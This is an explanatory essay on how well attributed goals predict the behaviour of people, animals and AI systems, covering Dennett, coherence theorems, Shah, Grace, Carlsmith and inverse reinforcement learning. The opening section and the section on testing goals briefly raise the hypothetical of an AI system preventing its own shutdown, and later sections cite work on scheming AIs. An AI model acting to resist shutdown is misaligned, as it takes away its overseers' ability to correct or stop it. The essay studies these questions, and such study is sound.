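# How well goals predict what AI systems and people do

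## What it means to predict a system by its goals

People predict one another largely by asking what the other person wants. If a woman wants to catch the 6.15 train, her colleagues can expect her to leave the office before six without knowing anything about her muscles or nerves. They decide what she wants, then assume she will do whatever seems likely to get it. The same method is used by shopkeepers to predict customers and by biologists to predict birds. Much of the argument about artificial intelligence also relies on it. For example, some people worry that an AI system would stop anyone from turning it off, since it cannot finish its task while it is off. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, observes in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) that this worry is a prediction from a goal.

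For the purpose of prediction, a goal is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, that an agent's actions tend to bring about and that an observer uses to predict those actions. A goal attribution is a claim that a particular system has a particular goal. Some goal attributions let observers predict behaviour very well, while others only redescribe what observers already knew.

### Three ways to predict one chess move

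Suppose a chess program can capture its opponent's knight but would lose a rook a few moves later if it did. Will it capture the knight?

One way to predict a computer's next move is to record the electrical state of every transistor and use the laws of physics to calculate forward until the move appears on the screen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this approach, and two others that take less work, the names still in use. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) calls this one the physical stance. It should always work in principle, but nobody could carry it out for a computer.

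A programmer would read the code instead. She might find that the program searches several moves ahead and adds up the pieces left on the board, and she could work through the same steps by hand. This is the design stance, which assumes that a thing will do what its design equips it to do. Almost anyone can say when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. (If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, Dennett adds, it is time to go back to physics.)

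Most chess players would instead reason that the program wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and so will leave the knight alone. They would be taking the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This takes seconds and requires no knowledge of the code. It is also riskier, because a badly written program might take the knight anyway, and only someone who had read the code would have predicted it.

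### From beliefs and desires to an action

The intentional stance is a procedure for predicting what a system will do. The observer decides to treat the system as rational, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts the action that would further those wants if the beliefs were true.

Dennett gives rules for attributing beliefs, desires and rationality to an agent. For beliefs, the predictor assumes that the agent knows every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has put within reach. This credits people with slightly too much, since they forget things, and it leaves out their false beliefs, each of which needs its own explanation, such as that a trusted friend told them so. For desires, the predictor starts with survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain and a few others, then adds whatever the agent believes is a means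 to those. For rationality, the predictor starts by assuming it is perfect and revises downward as the evidence demands. Speech allows far more specific attributions, such as the desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette, but people often have to say something more precise than they had in mind, so a stated desire can be more specific than the actual one.

To work out a person's belief, desire or action, an observer needs to know the other two, so a desire alone does not predict what the person will do. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) retells a standard illustration from Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will take the one she is offered only if she knows it is an ice cream cone, and not if she thinks it is axle grease offered as a joke. She will also refuse it if she believes that accepting would put her under an obligation she wants to avoid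 more than she wants the cone.

The inference is no easier in the other direction, from actions to beliefs and desires. Suppose Ann accepts a bet that pays her £10 if it rains tomorrow and costs her £10 if it stays dry. Let *p* be the probability she gives to rain. If a pound lost matters to her as much as a pound won, she gains by accepting when 10*p* > 10(1 − *p*), so an observer can infer that *p* is above 1/2. If losses matter twice as much to her as gains, the condition becomes 10*p* > 20(1 − *p*), and he can infer that *p* is above 2/3. Or perhaps she expects a dry day and just enjoys betting. To infer either her belief or her desires from her choice, the observer has to assume the other. He also has to assume that she is choosing sensibly, because if she decided by tossing a coin, he learns nothing about either.

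An observer can make almost any past behaviour look purposeful by adjusting the beliefs and desires he attributes to the system together. A simple proof shows that every behaviour maximises some utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers). So the fact that a goal fits a system's past behaviour is only weak evidence for that goal. The goal should be judged by held-out prediction, meaning how well it predicts behaviour that the observer did not use to infer it.

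### What the goal adds for a thermostat, a chess program and a person

Dennett uses a lectern as the limiting case. We could say the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. The prediction is perfectly accurate but worthless, because everyone already knew the lectern would not move and could choose the belief and desire to fit.

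Predicting by goals works a little better for a thermostat. "It wants the room at 20 degrees and thinks the room is at 18, so it will switch on the boiler" is a true forecast. But "the switch closes below 20 degrees" is shorter and gives the same forecast. It also explains why the same device, wired differently, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, which is harder to see when we describe the device as wanting a warm room. The goal is useful to someone who doesn't know how a thermostat works inside, but an engineer can predict the thermostat just as well without it.

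Dennett concedes that the intentional stance often cannot predict the exact move a chess program will make, but it can narrow the legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones. If a position has thirty legal moves, a blind guess is right one time in thirty, while a guess among six reasonable moves is right about one time in six. That is a large gain for very little work. The program's code would give a better prediction, but only to someone willing to run it.

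When we predict people, we usually have no alternative to describing them by their goals. Dennett imagines a Martian physicist who can track every particle in a town, competing at prediction against an ordinary human observer. A woman answers her telephone, learns that the caller is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same forecast only after computing the motion of every vehicle on the route, and he cannot see that thousands of different routes, gestures and wordings would have led to the same dinner.

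The method is also limited when applied to people. It cannot predict exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, though it may justify great confidence that he will not buy utilities today. When someone holds contradictory beliefs or deceives herself, it gives no stable answer about what she believes, and Dennett thinks no hidden fact would settle the question.

### Goals as compressed descriptions

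*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses an idea from information theory to explain how one attribution can be better than another if both are only ways of describing behaviour. Listing every dot in a grid of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular stripes with nine dots out of place, a much shorter message can give the rule for the stripes and then the nine exceptions, at about ten bits each. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. If noise has scrambled the dots completely, no shorter description exists, so there is no pattern.

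Predicting behaviour from a goal is like describing a pattern of dots by a rule with some exceptions, where the behaviour corresponds to the dots, the goal to the rule, and lapses to the exceptions. Dennett shows how much calculation this can avoid with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next tick, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. Applying this rule to each cell predicts the grid perfectly. In principle, a general-purpose computer that plays chess could be built inside the grid from roughly ten trillion cells. Predicting its play cell by cell would mean calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks, while an observer who treats it as a chess player only has to work out White's best move. The observer will sometimes be wrong, because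 the chess program may be poor or stray debris may break the machine.

Dennett doubts that there is a single answer to how many errors are worth tolerating for a simpler description. One bettor can use a crude pattern and budget for frequent losses while another uses an elaborate one and loses less often, and both can get rich. He accepts that two interpretations of the same woman might predict her equally well for years, then differ about some momentous decision of hers, with no deeper fact to settle which set of beliefs and desires is really hers. Readers who think that an agent must have one true goal will find this hard to accept.

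The account also distinguishes the claim that a goal describes a pattern in a system's behaviour from the claim that something inside the system has the same structure as that pattern and produces it. The first claim can be true without the second, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics though nobody supposes that a bird contains a statement of them.

### Block's lookup table

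Block argues that behaviour alone does not settle whether a system is intelligent, and his argument applies to goals with little change. Two people could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. He imagines a large, well-funded team writing down every one in which the second party's replies make sense, perhaps by asking each time what his Aunt Bertha would have answered. A simple machine stores the list. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the conversation so far and prints the next line. Its replies are sensible for the whole hour, whatever anyone types. Yet Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since one of the programmers thought of any clever pun it prints.

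His second example involves a goal. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, Black on one board and White on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. On each board he seems to have a deep plan to win. But his opponents do all the planning, and if one of them left the room, Jones would have no moves to copy.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, rejects the conclusion and holds that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes. A practical objection is that nobody will ever build the machine, because even if the questioner had only a thousand possible remarks at each of twenty turns, the list would need 10^60 branches. Dennett uses the same growth in possibilities to argue that a brain must contain some compact, general system of representation, though he calls this a good bet and not a certainty. But Block's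 argument requires only that the machine be possible, because if identical behaviour could come from a plan or from a list, behaviour alone does not show which one is at work.

It helps to distinguish explicit goals from as-if goals. An explicit goal is one that the system represents and uses internally to select its actions. An as-if goal is one that fits the system's behaviour, whether or not anything inside the system represents it. The lookup machine can have an as-if goal, such as keeping up its end of the conversation, without an explicit one.

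Whether a system has a goal or only acts as if it does can matter even to someone who only wants forecasts. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives a small example. One program plays noughts and crosses by minimax, working through the possible continuations and picking the move whose worst outcome is best. Another looks up its move for each position in a table. They play identically. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax program reads the new rules and still plays perfectly, while the table program makes its old moves and loses to almost anyone. Someone could add a second table for the reversed game and a third for the next variation, but any set of tables that can actually be built will leave some variations out, and in those the as-if goal no longer predicts the program's moves.

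### Do goal attributions in biology state facts?

Biologists have long faced this problem. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) asks whether their talk of goals describes something real, reflects a human habit of seeing purposes everywhere, or is a useful fiction. His answer depends on the kind of goal talk.

The widest kind covers everything from a tadpole's growth to a salmon's return to its home stream. Okasha is sceptical of it because, he argues, observed behaviour does little to settle what the goal is. For example, plankton that rise and sink over the day keep the light around them roughly constant, and probably also avoid predators. These outcomes go together in a lake, so showing that the animals respond to light takes an experiment with a lamp. He concludes that such attributions could state objective facts only if the processes shared some internal mechanism, most plausibly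 a representation of the end state. This standard is stricter than Dennett's because it requires an explicit goal, while Dennett accepts systems that only behave as if they had one.

Experiments can help show whether an animal has something like beliefs and desires. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test with rats that press a lever for food. The experimenter first makes the food unattractive by conditioning. A rat that then stops pressing is sensitive to the food's current value, while one that keeps pressing is acting from habit. Dickinson argues that rats pass this test. Other experiments show that the hunting spider *Portia* follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view when it takes long detours to its prey, even though it loses sight of the prey on the way and appears to have planned the route. Okasha thinks that explaining this behavior by the spider's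 plans would get in the way of understanding it.

Evolutionary biologists talk about goals in another sense when they say that swallows migrate because they want to escape the cold. They mean that migration evolved because it helped swallows survive and reproduce. Okasha argues that this is more than a figure of speech, provided the organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits mostly serve the same end. An ant infected with a liver fluke forages normally, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it and so complete the parasite's life cycle. No single goal of the ant's explains both habits, and a biologist who insists on finding one will misunderstand its behavior.

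### Three tests for a goal attribution

An observer can put any goal attribution to three tests, whether the system is a person, a rat or a program.

The goal should predict behaviour more accurately than a baseline that assumes no goal, such as guessing at random or expecting the system to repeat what it did last time. A high score proves little without that comparison, as the lectern example shows. Dennett applies the same standard to astrology when he remarks that people have got rich by selling its patterns but nobody has by betting on them.

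The goal, together with the beliefs it needs and a list of exceptions, should take less space to state than the behaviour it describes, and it should compare well with a plain account of the mechanism. Researchers have since based numerical measures of goal-directedness on such comparisons. This brevity requirement rules out the empty goal of "following exactly this policy", because stating that goal takes as long as stating the policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It does not rule out "choose actions whose names begin with A", which is very short. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* excludes that goal but acknowledges having no theoretical rule for doing so. Requiring a goal to be an outcome helps with that case, since an action does not cause its name to begin with a particular letter.

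The hardest of the three tests to pass is *success in circumstances not yet observed*. It is also the one people usually care about, because they want to know what the system will do when the rules change, when the reward loses its value or when someone tries to switch it off. A prediction can fail this test even when the observer is right about the goal, because the observer may be wrong about what the system knows. For example, a minimax player that never received the reversed rules would lose as badly as the table does, even though its procedure for pursuing a win was intact.

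## Whether capable systems must act as if they had a goal

If every sufficiently capable system had to act as if it had a goal, observers could use goals to predict a new AI system's behaviour before seeing it do anything. Several writers on AI risk have thought that the mathematics of rational choice supports something close to this. Their reasoning, known as the coherence argument, starts from the fact that a trader can lead an agent with inconsistent preferences to give up things it values through a series of trades it willingly accepts. A very capable agent would presumably avoid such losses, so it should have consistent preferences, and an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising a utility function.

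### A money pump with three fruits

The trick works on circular preferences. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives an example with fruit. An agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. It has an apple and will pay 1p to swap its fruit for one it prefers. A trader offers a quince for the apple and a penny, then a pear for the quince and a penny, and finally an apple for the pear and a penny. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with the apple it began with, but 3p poorer. Because it preferred the new fruit at every step, it will make the same trades again, and after a hundred rounds it will have lost £3. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a version with pizza in which the person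 pays a penny for only one of the three swaps and makes the other two for free, but still ends up worse off.

No utility function fits the fruit preferences, because it would have to assign the apple a higher number than the pear, the pear a higher number than the quince, and the quince a higher number than the apple.

Most choices also involve chance, and for these what matters is expected utility. A bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × £10 − 0.5 × £4 = £3. Expected utility is the same kind of sum, with the agent's utilities in place of pounds and its degrees of belief in place of the coin's probabilities.

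In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved exactly when an agent's preferences fit this pattern. Their theorem, which the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, presents as the classical coherence theorem, concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
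- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The fruit cycle breaks this one.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other half of the lottery is the same in both cases, and likewise for any other probability above zero.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, the agent will give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C when the risk of C is small enough, and will keep B when the risk is large enough.

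An agent ranks lotteries by expected utility for some utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

The theorem is proved, but it contains nothing about traders or losses. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales separates the further claims that the coherence argument needs. The first is that breaking any of the axioms exposes an agent to a sure loss. The second is that highly capable AI systems will avoid such losses, which is a prediction about what developers will build. For the conclusion to be useful, it must also be true that knowing a system maximises some utility function helps people predict what it will do. Bales thinks the argument fails as it stands, but that what remains might support better versions.

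### Agents that cannot rank everything

*There are no coherence theorems* reviews the results that AI safety writers usually cite and finds none that links maximising expected utility with avoiding losses in the way the argument requires. The weak point is completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. A woman may be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg once a dollar was added to it. If she still prefers neither, she has a gap in her preferences, and no utility function represents them.

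A trader can try to exploit this gap in her preferences. She does not prefer the egg she owns to the album, so she may swap. She does not prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, so she may swap again, which leaves her with the egg and a dollar less. But her preferences do not require either swap. She can protect herself by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg, she then refuses the egg minus a dollar. *There are no coherence theorems* proves that this rule never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee both the trades on offer and her own later choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) credits Petersen with a formal version of the point. *Let's look for coherence theorems* precisely states the general claim that any strategy other than maximising utility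 could be strictly improved on, and proves it false.

Defenders reply that the critics have picked the wrong theorem. One, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, points to the complete class theorem instead. A policy is dominated if some other policy does better in at least one set of circumstances and worse in none. By the complete class theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the circumstances. This theorem links avoiding losses to maximising expected utility, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not. But the complete class theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive, so it cannot show that an agent must have such preferences.

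Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does succeed when the aim is only to model behaviour, but he points out that nobody has found one for continuity. An agent could violate continuity by refusing to accept any risk of some disaster, however small, for the sake of a gain. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of the disaster, and the same to avoid a 0.1% or 0.001% chance. This may be odd, but it never leads to a guaranteed loss, and Bales sees no reason why an advanced system would have to avoid behaving this way.

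A few gaps like these do limited harm to forecasts. An observer who knows what the woman with the egg wants can still predict that she will never take the egg minus a dollar when she could have the egg, but he can't predict whether she will choose the egg or the album.

### A utility function for a robot that only twitches

Rohin Shah's objection in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* would hold even if all these problems were fixed. He argues that we would learn nothing from being told that a system maximises expected utility.

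His construction works for any agent. Write U(*h*, *a*) for the utility of taking action *a* after history *h*, where the history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. Let U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. Take a robot that only twitches its left arm, then its right, then its left twice more. It scores 1 at each step, for a total of 4, and any other sequence would score at most 3, so the robot maximises its utility perfectly. No trader can money-pump it either, because it values nothing that he could take away. The same construction covers an agent that follows a randomly generated list of actions and, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out, an "agent" that does nothing at all. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) concedes the same point about utilities over histories, even though its purpose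 is to find a useful measure of goal-directedness.

The axioms do not rule the robot out if an outcome is a complete history of the universe, because each history happens at most once and an observer can always rank the one that occurred above those that did not. The axioms exclude more if outcomes are world states, meaning how things stand at one moment. An apple and £9.97 is then the same outcome however the agent got it, so an agent that began with an apple and £10 and went once round the fruit cycle has chosen the state with less money. If it prefers more money to less everywhere else, no utility function over states fits all its choices. A utility function over histories does, because it can assign higher utility to histories in which the agent swaps fruit.

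People care about histories as well as world states. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to travel to Paris and then pays to return. He ends up where he started with less money, but he has not made a mistake, because he wanted to spend some time in Paris. Shah also thinks that utilities over world states alone leave out things that matter, and he sees no reason to assume that an AI system would have such utilities.

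Shah concludes that intelligence alone does not imply a goal. A system could predict the world extremely well without its predictions affecting what it did. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but says that anyone who relies on this is making an empirical claim about what people build, rather than a mathematical argument.

### How much a short utility function excludes

Shah's utility function for the robot repeats the robot's behaviour in full, so it fails the brevity requirement. A much shorter utility function does rule out some behaviours, and simple counting shows how many.

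An agent that faces twenty situations, with two possible actions in each, has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible policies. There are only 2,047 strings of ten or fewer binary digits, so in any fixed notation, utility functions of that length can pick out at most 2,047 of those policies, about one in 512. Shah's construction needs twenty digits, one for each situation. The count assumes that each utility function has a single best policy. A function that gives every outcome the same number is very short but permits every policy, so an observer who wants predictions must also exclude such functions.

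So the claim that a system maximises a short utility function over states of the world, with few ties, is a strong one, because most possible behaviour would refute it. Whether it is true of any particular AI system is an empirical question. Shah accepts part of this. He expects that a system built to maximise a utility function *written down inside it* would usually behave in a goal-directed way, because such a function would have to be fairly simple.

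One reply to Shah is to define goal-directedness in terms of brevity. A program can predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that modeled the whole world and searched for the twitches with the best consequences would be much longer and predict no better. But the quickest way to predict a chess program is to ask which move would help it win. On this view, a system is goal-directed when the best model of it treats it as pursuing a goal. The best model can mean either the most practical one for a given observer or the shortest possible one.

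Shah answers that many people with no technical training, including some of his relatives, have no better way to predict their laptops than to treat them as having goals, yet they have no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. A goal can be someone's best model of a system because that person knows very little about it. This is a good objection to the version about a given observer. It is a weaker objection to the version about the shortest program, which does not depend on what anyone knows, though nobody can search all the programs that might predict a large AI system. In practice, observers have to check how accurate their predictions from a goal are, and laptop owners who did this would soon find that theirs are poor.

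### Pressure on agents that already want something

Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks Shah has shown less than his readers often suppose. She argues that consistency can matter without ruling out any behaviour, as long as it makes some behaviour more likely. She also holds that an agent can be inconsistent even when some utility function fits everything it does, because its internal preferences may conflict.

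Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for a membership limited to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes, so she spends $52 a year more than under the original deal and gets less. Some utility function fits this sequence, such as one that values agreeing to offers. But suppose the program internally prefers the user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these differently from one comparison to the next. Then it is wasting money by its own preferences and has a reason to change. If it doesn't change itself, its makers may change it, or users may move to a rival that wastes less.

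Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a figure like twelve. It is very unlikely to come to want one exact sequence of trades for its own sake. It will also stop undoing its own work, whereas a company that goes through three chief executives with different plans spends much of its effort reversing earlier decisions.

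She offers this as a guess and says she does not know how strong the pressure is. Humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, and economists have measured this inconsistency using budget choices. According to AI Impacts, the pressure changes an agent from within only if the agent can notice the inconsistency and alter its own preferences, the likely losses are large enough to matter to it, and it responds to them by becoming consistent. It might instead conclude that losing money is good, because it considered each of the trades that lost the money good.

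Levine notes that the classical theory also assumes unlimited computation, since an exact maximiser has to update its beliefs perfectly and compare an exponentially large number of possible futures. A system with limited computation might do better to keep a few inconsistencies that nobody is likely to exploit than to use computation removing them.

Developers could instead apply the pressure directly. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), an economics working paper, proposes penalising a model during training whenever its choices violate the axioms. If the violations fell to zero, the choices would fit some utility function, but the developers would not have specified which one. An earlier version warns that the model's utility function and its probabilities "could be terrible". A forecaster who learned that a model had passed such training would know that some utility function fit its choices.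 He would still have to find out what it was, and it might be as long and strange as the robot's.

### Why AI systems might fit a goal better than people do

If mathematics does not settle whether capable AI systems must act as if they had a goal, the answer depends on how people build them. There are reasons to expect an artificial agent's behavior to fit a goal more closely than a person's does.

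One reason to think capable systems must act as if they had a goal is their training. In reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, a program scores the system's actions with a single number and training pushes that number up. A person's wants come from hunger, family, friends and work, and no single score combines them. But Levine warns that a trained agent often does not adopt its reward as its own utility function, especially in conditions unlike those of its training. Developers also train chat assistants for several objectives, first to predict text, then to follow instructions and please human judges, and in recent years often to have a particular character and to solve mathematics and coding problems. *Absolutist AI* (2023) adds that the pressure towards maximising depends on what the reward measures. Coherence arguments assume a reward that responds only to the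 value of outcomes, and developers who want a system to respect absolute constraints can train it differently.

Economic demand is a second reason to expect capable systems to act as if they had a goal. Shah set out this case in January 2019. People want AI systems that help them achieve their goals, and a system that searches for ways to reach a goal can find methods its makers never thought of, as the Go program AlphaGo did with its 37th move against a human champion. Shah was not fully convinced, because the person and the system only have to reach the goal together. A person could decide each morning what to do and have the system plan no further than that evening. He also pointed out that the reinforcement-learning agents of the time mostly repeated what had worked before and rarely coped with situations unlike their training.

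Demand for systems that finish long tasks has grown since then. Levine reports that in 2019 AI systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person seconds, and that by May 2026 they did so on tasks that take about sixteen hours. A system must recover from many setbacks to complete tasks that long, as we would expect of something pursuing a goal. But the figure measures only success on tasks, and Levine notes that it involves no definition of a goal.

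Developers may not be able to avoid goals by training a system to imitate a person, because the person has goals. Shah once offered imitation as an example of an agent without a goal of its own. But to predict what the person would do in a situation she has never faced, the imitator may have to work out how she would pursue her goals, and then it will be about as goal-directed as she is.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* gives a related argument based on flexibility. A person can take on an unfamiliar task, reason about how to achieve it, and often do a decent job on the first try. We want AI systems that can do the same across many kinds of work, and reasoning explicitly about how to reach a goal suits that much better than a stock of fixed responses.

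### Why training might produce habits instead

Carlsmith also explains why a goal might describe a trained system badly. People often picture an AI system as having one part that holds a goal and another that pursues whatever goal is there. He calls this clean goal-directedness. Training might equally produce a messy kind, in which impulses and rules of thumb, each triggered by particular circumstances, lead to behaviour that looks purposeful. The extreme cases are systems that he and others call "sphex-ish", after a digger wasp known for its rigid routine. These systems seem to pursue a goal but stop promoting it when their circumstances change slightly.

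Carlsmith suspects that human beings are somewhere in the middle. We can plan for almost any end, but we also take a biscuit when we pass the jar, and we are honest without calculating whether it will benefit us. More planning would not always make us more effective. A bond trader who has absorbed the right rules of thumb will often beat one who reasons through every trade, although the same rules would work badly if he moved to cryptocurrency. Since every real system has limited resources and experience, Carlsmith expects even AI systems somewhat above human level to rely on such rules to some extent. His example of a mixed case is AlphaStar, a program trained to play the computer game StarCraft, which adapts to many situations in ways that help it win but is brittle in others. Some researchers go further and argue that language models are not natural optimisers at all.

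In a messy system, values and abilities can be hard to separate. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob hates what happens to the animals but wants to donate his wages to animal charities, while Fred loves the work. If both want to do the job well, we would expect them to perform equally based on that goal alone. Carlsmith expects Fred to do better because Bob's compassion will slow him down.

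Someone who expects a model to learn habits can decline to attribute any goal to it. If the model does well in training, they will say only, in Carlsmith's words, "It's a policy. It gets high reward on the training distribution." Carlsmith's own report instead assumes, for the sake of argument, that models will behave competently in new conditions and in line with the goals he attributes to them. But he considers confusion about goal-directedness one of the most likely ways the whole discussion of AI alignment could be misguided, and he singles out the habit of picturing AI systems as expected utility maximisers.

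Shah doubts that a system's goal would be the best basis for predicting its behavior, even if it had one. He can predict that Magnus Carlsen would beat him at chess without being able to predict a single move, and knowing an AI system's goal would similarly help predict the outcome but not the individual actions. But "an agent seeking a particular goal" is one of the simplest models of a system, and the people who build it usually know much more about it. He expects them to make better predictions by refining that model with what they know.

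## Inferring and measuring goals from behaviour

To treat a system as an agent with a particular goal, an observer has to work out what the goal is, often from the system's behaviour alone. Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with a policy, which is a way of choosing actions, and searches for the reward function behind it, which gives a number to each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, searching for the policy that earns the most reward under a given reward function. Researchers hope that machines could use inverse reinforcement learning to learn what people want by watching them. But people make mistakes, and someone who wanted one thing and made a mistake can look exactly like someone who wanted another and succeeded.

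### Three explanations for ordering tea

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split any explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the rewards into actions, biases included. Take a woman who always orders tea when a café offers tea or coffee. At least three explanations fit:

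- She likes tea (tea scores 1, coffee 0) and picks the drink with the higher score.
- She dislikes tea (tea scores −1, coffee 0) and picks the drink with the lower score.
- She doesn't care (both score 0) and orders tea whatever the scores are.

Any observed behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a possible planner that would produce that behaviour no matter what rewards it received. So unless an observer assumes something about the planner, they cannot rule out any reward function from behaviour alone.

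All three explanations predict that she will order tea, so a waiter can ignore the difference between them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so he has nothing left to predict. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help her, or to predict what she will do once her planning changes. If she dislikes tea but orders it because she chooses the option she scores lower, she will switch to coffee once a friend cures her of choosing that way. An assistant that knows nothing about the true rewards can also do a lot of damage, because whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

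In their less contrived poker example, Alice has a full house and can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be going by his confidence. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet a sensible player with either one could make the same call.

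### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

If a woman chooses tea, it seems needlessly complicated to explain her choice by saying that she dislikes tea and always picks what she dislikes. Armstrong and Mindermann test this intuition by measuring complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that generates a planner and its reward function.

The shortest explanation of a person's behaviour need not identify their goals. Suppose the shortest program for their whole policy takes a million bits. Any planner and reward function that together produce the policy must contain enough information to write it out, so they can't take much less than a million bits either. A planner that ignores rewards and simply follows the policy, paired with a reward of zero for everything, takes a million bits plus a short instruction, so no explanation can be much shorter. The same is true of a planner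 that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the rewards in any explanation leaves the policy unchanged and adds only a few bits, so the true account of a person's goals is about as short as one that gives them the opposite goals.

These proofs assume a programming language that can express such conversions briefly. Somebody could design a language that gives the true explanation a one-digit code, but that would build the answer into the language. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help identify the true explanation.

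Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the empty ones. A reasonable account of a person has to state the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. The conjecture is plausible, but the case against simplicity doesn't depend on it, because the proof about reversed signs already shows that we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from what she wants to avoid.

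It would help to assume something about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that people must share some of them, since we often agree about what other people want. The usual one in computer science is noisy rationality: the better an action is for the agent, the more likely the agent is to take it. This rules out the woman who picks what she dislikes. But it treats errors as random, and people repeat the same errors, so a man who misses his train every morning appears to want to miss it. Some researchers instead model particular biases, such as giving too little weight to the future, and infer them together with the preferences.

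Looking inside the system can also help. If Alice were a program, her code might show whether she called because of the cards or because of Bob's manner, provided the variables stood for what their names suggested.

### Goal-seeker or device?

Before asking which goal a system has, an observer can ask whether a goal describes it better than a mechanical rule does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's contrast between the intentional and physical stances into a calculation. It defines a set of agent models, each of which pursues some goal, and a set of device models, each of which maps inputs directly to outputs. Let *A* be the average probability that the agent models assigned to the observed behaviour, and *D* the same for the device models. If the observer initially considers agents and devices equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is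 *A* / (*A* + *D*).

The test case is a triangle moving around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent models, the triangle heads for one of the balloons and usually takes the best step towards it. In the device models, it reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and its last move. That gives 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible device rules, even before allowing for errors. The scores below are negative logarithms of probability, so lower is better.

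| Path | Device score | Agent score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device, over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

The detour shows that a system can be bad at reaching its goal and still be easier to describe by that goal than by a rule. The random path shows a weakness of the method, which considers only two kinds of model. Guessing uniformly among four moves would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than either kind, but the calculation still gives a 92% probability that the system is a device.

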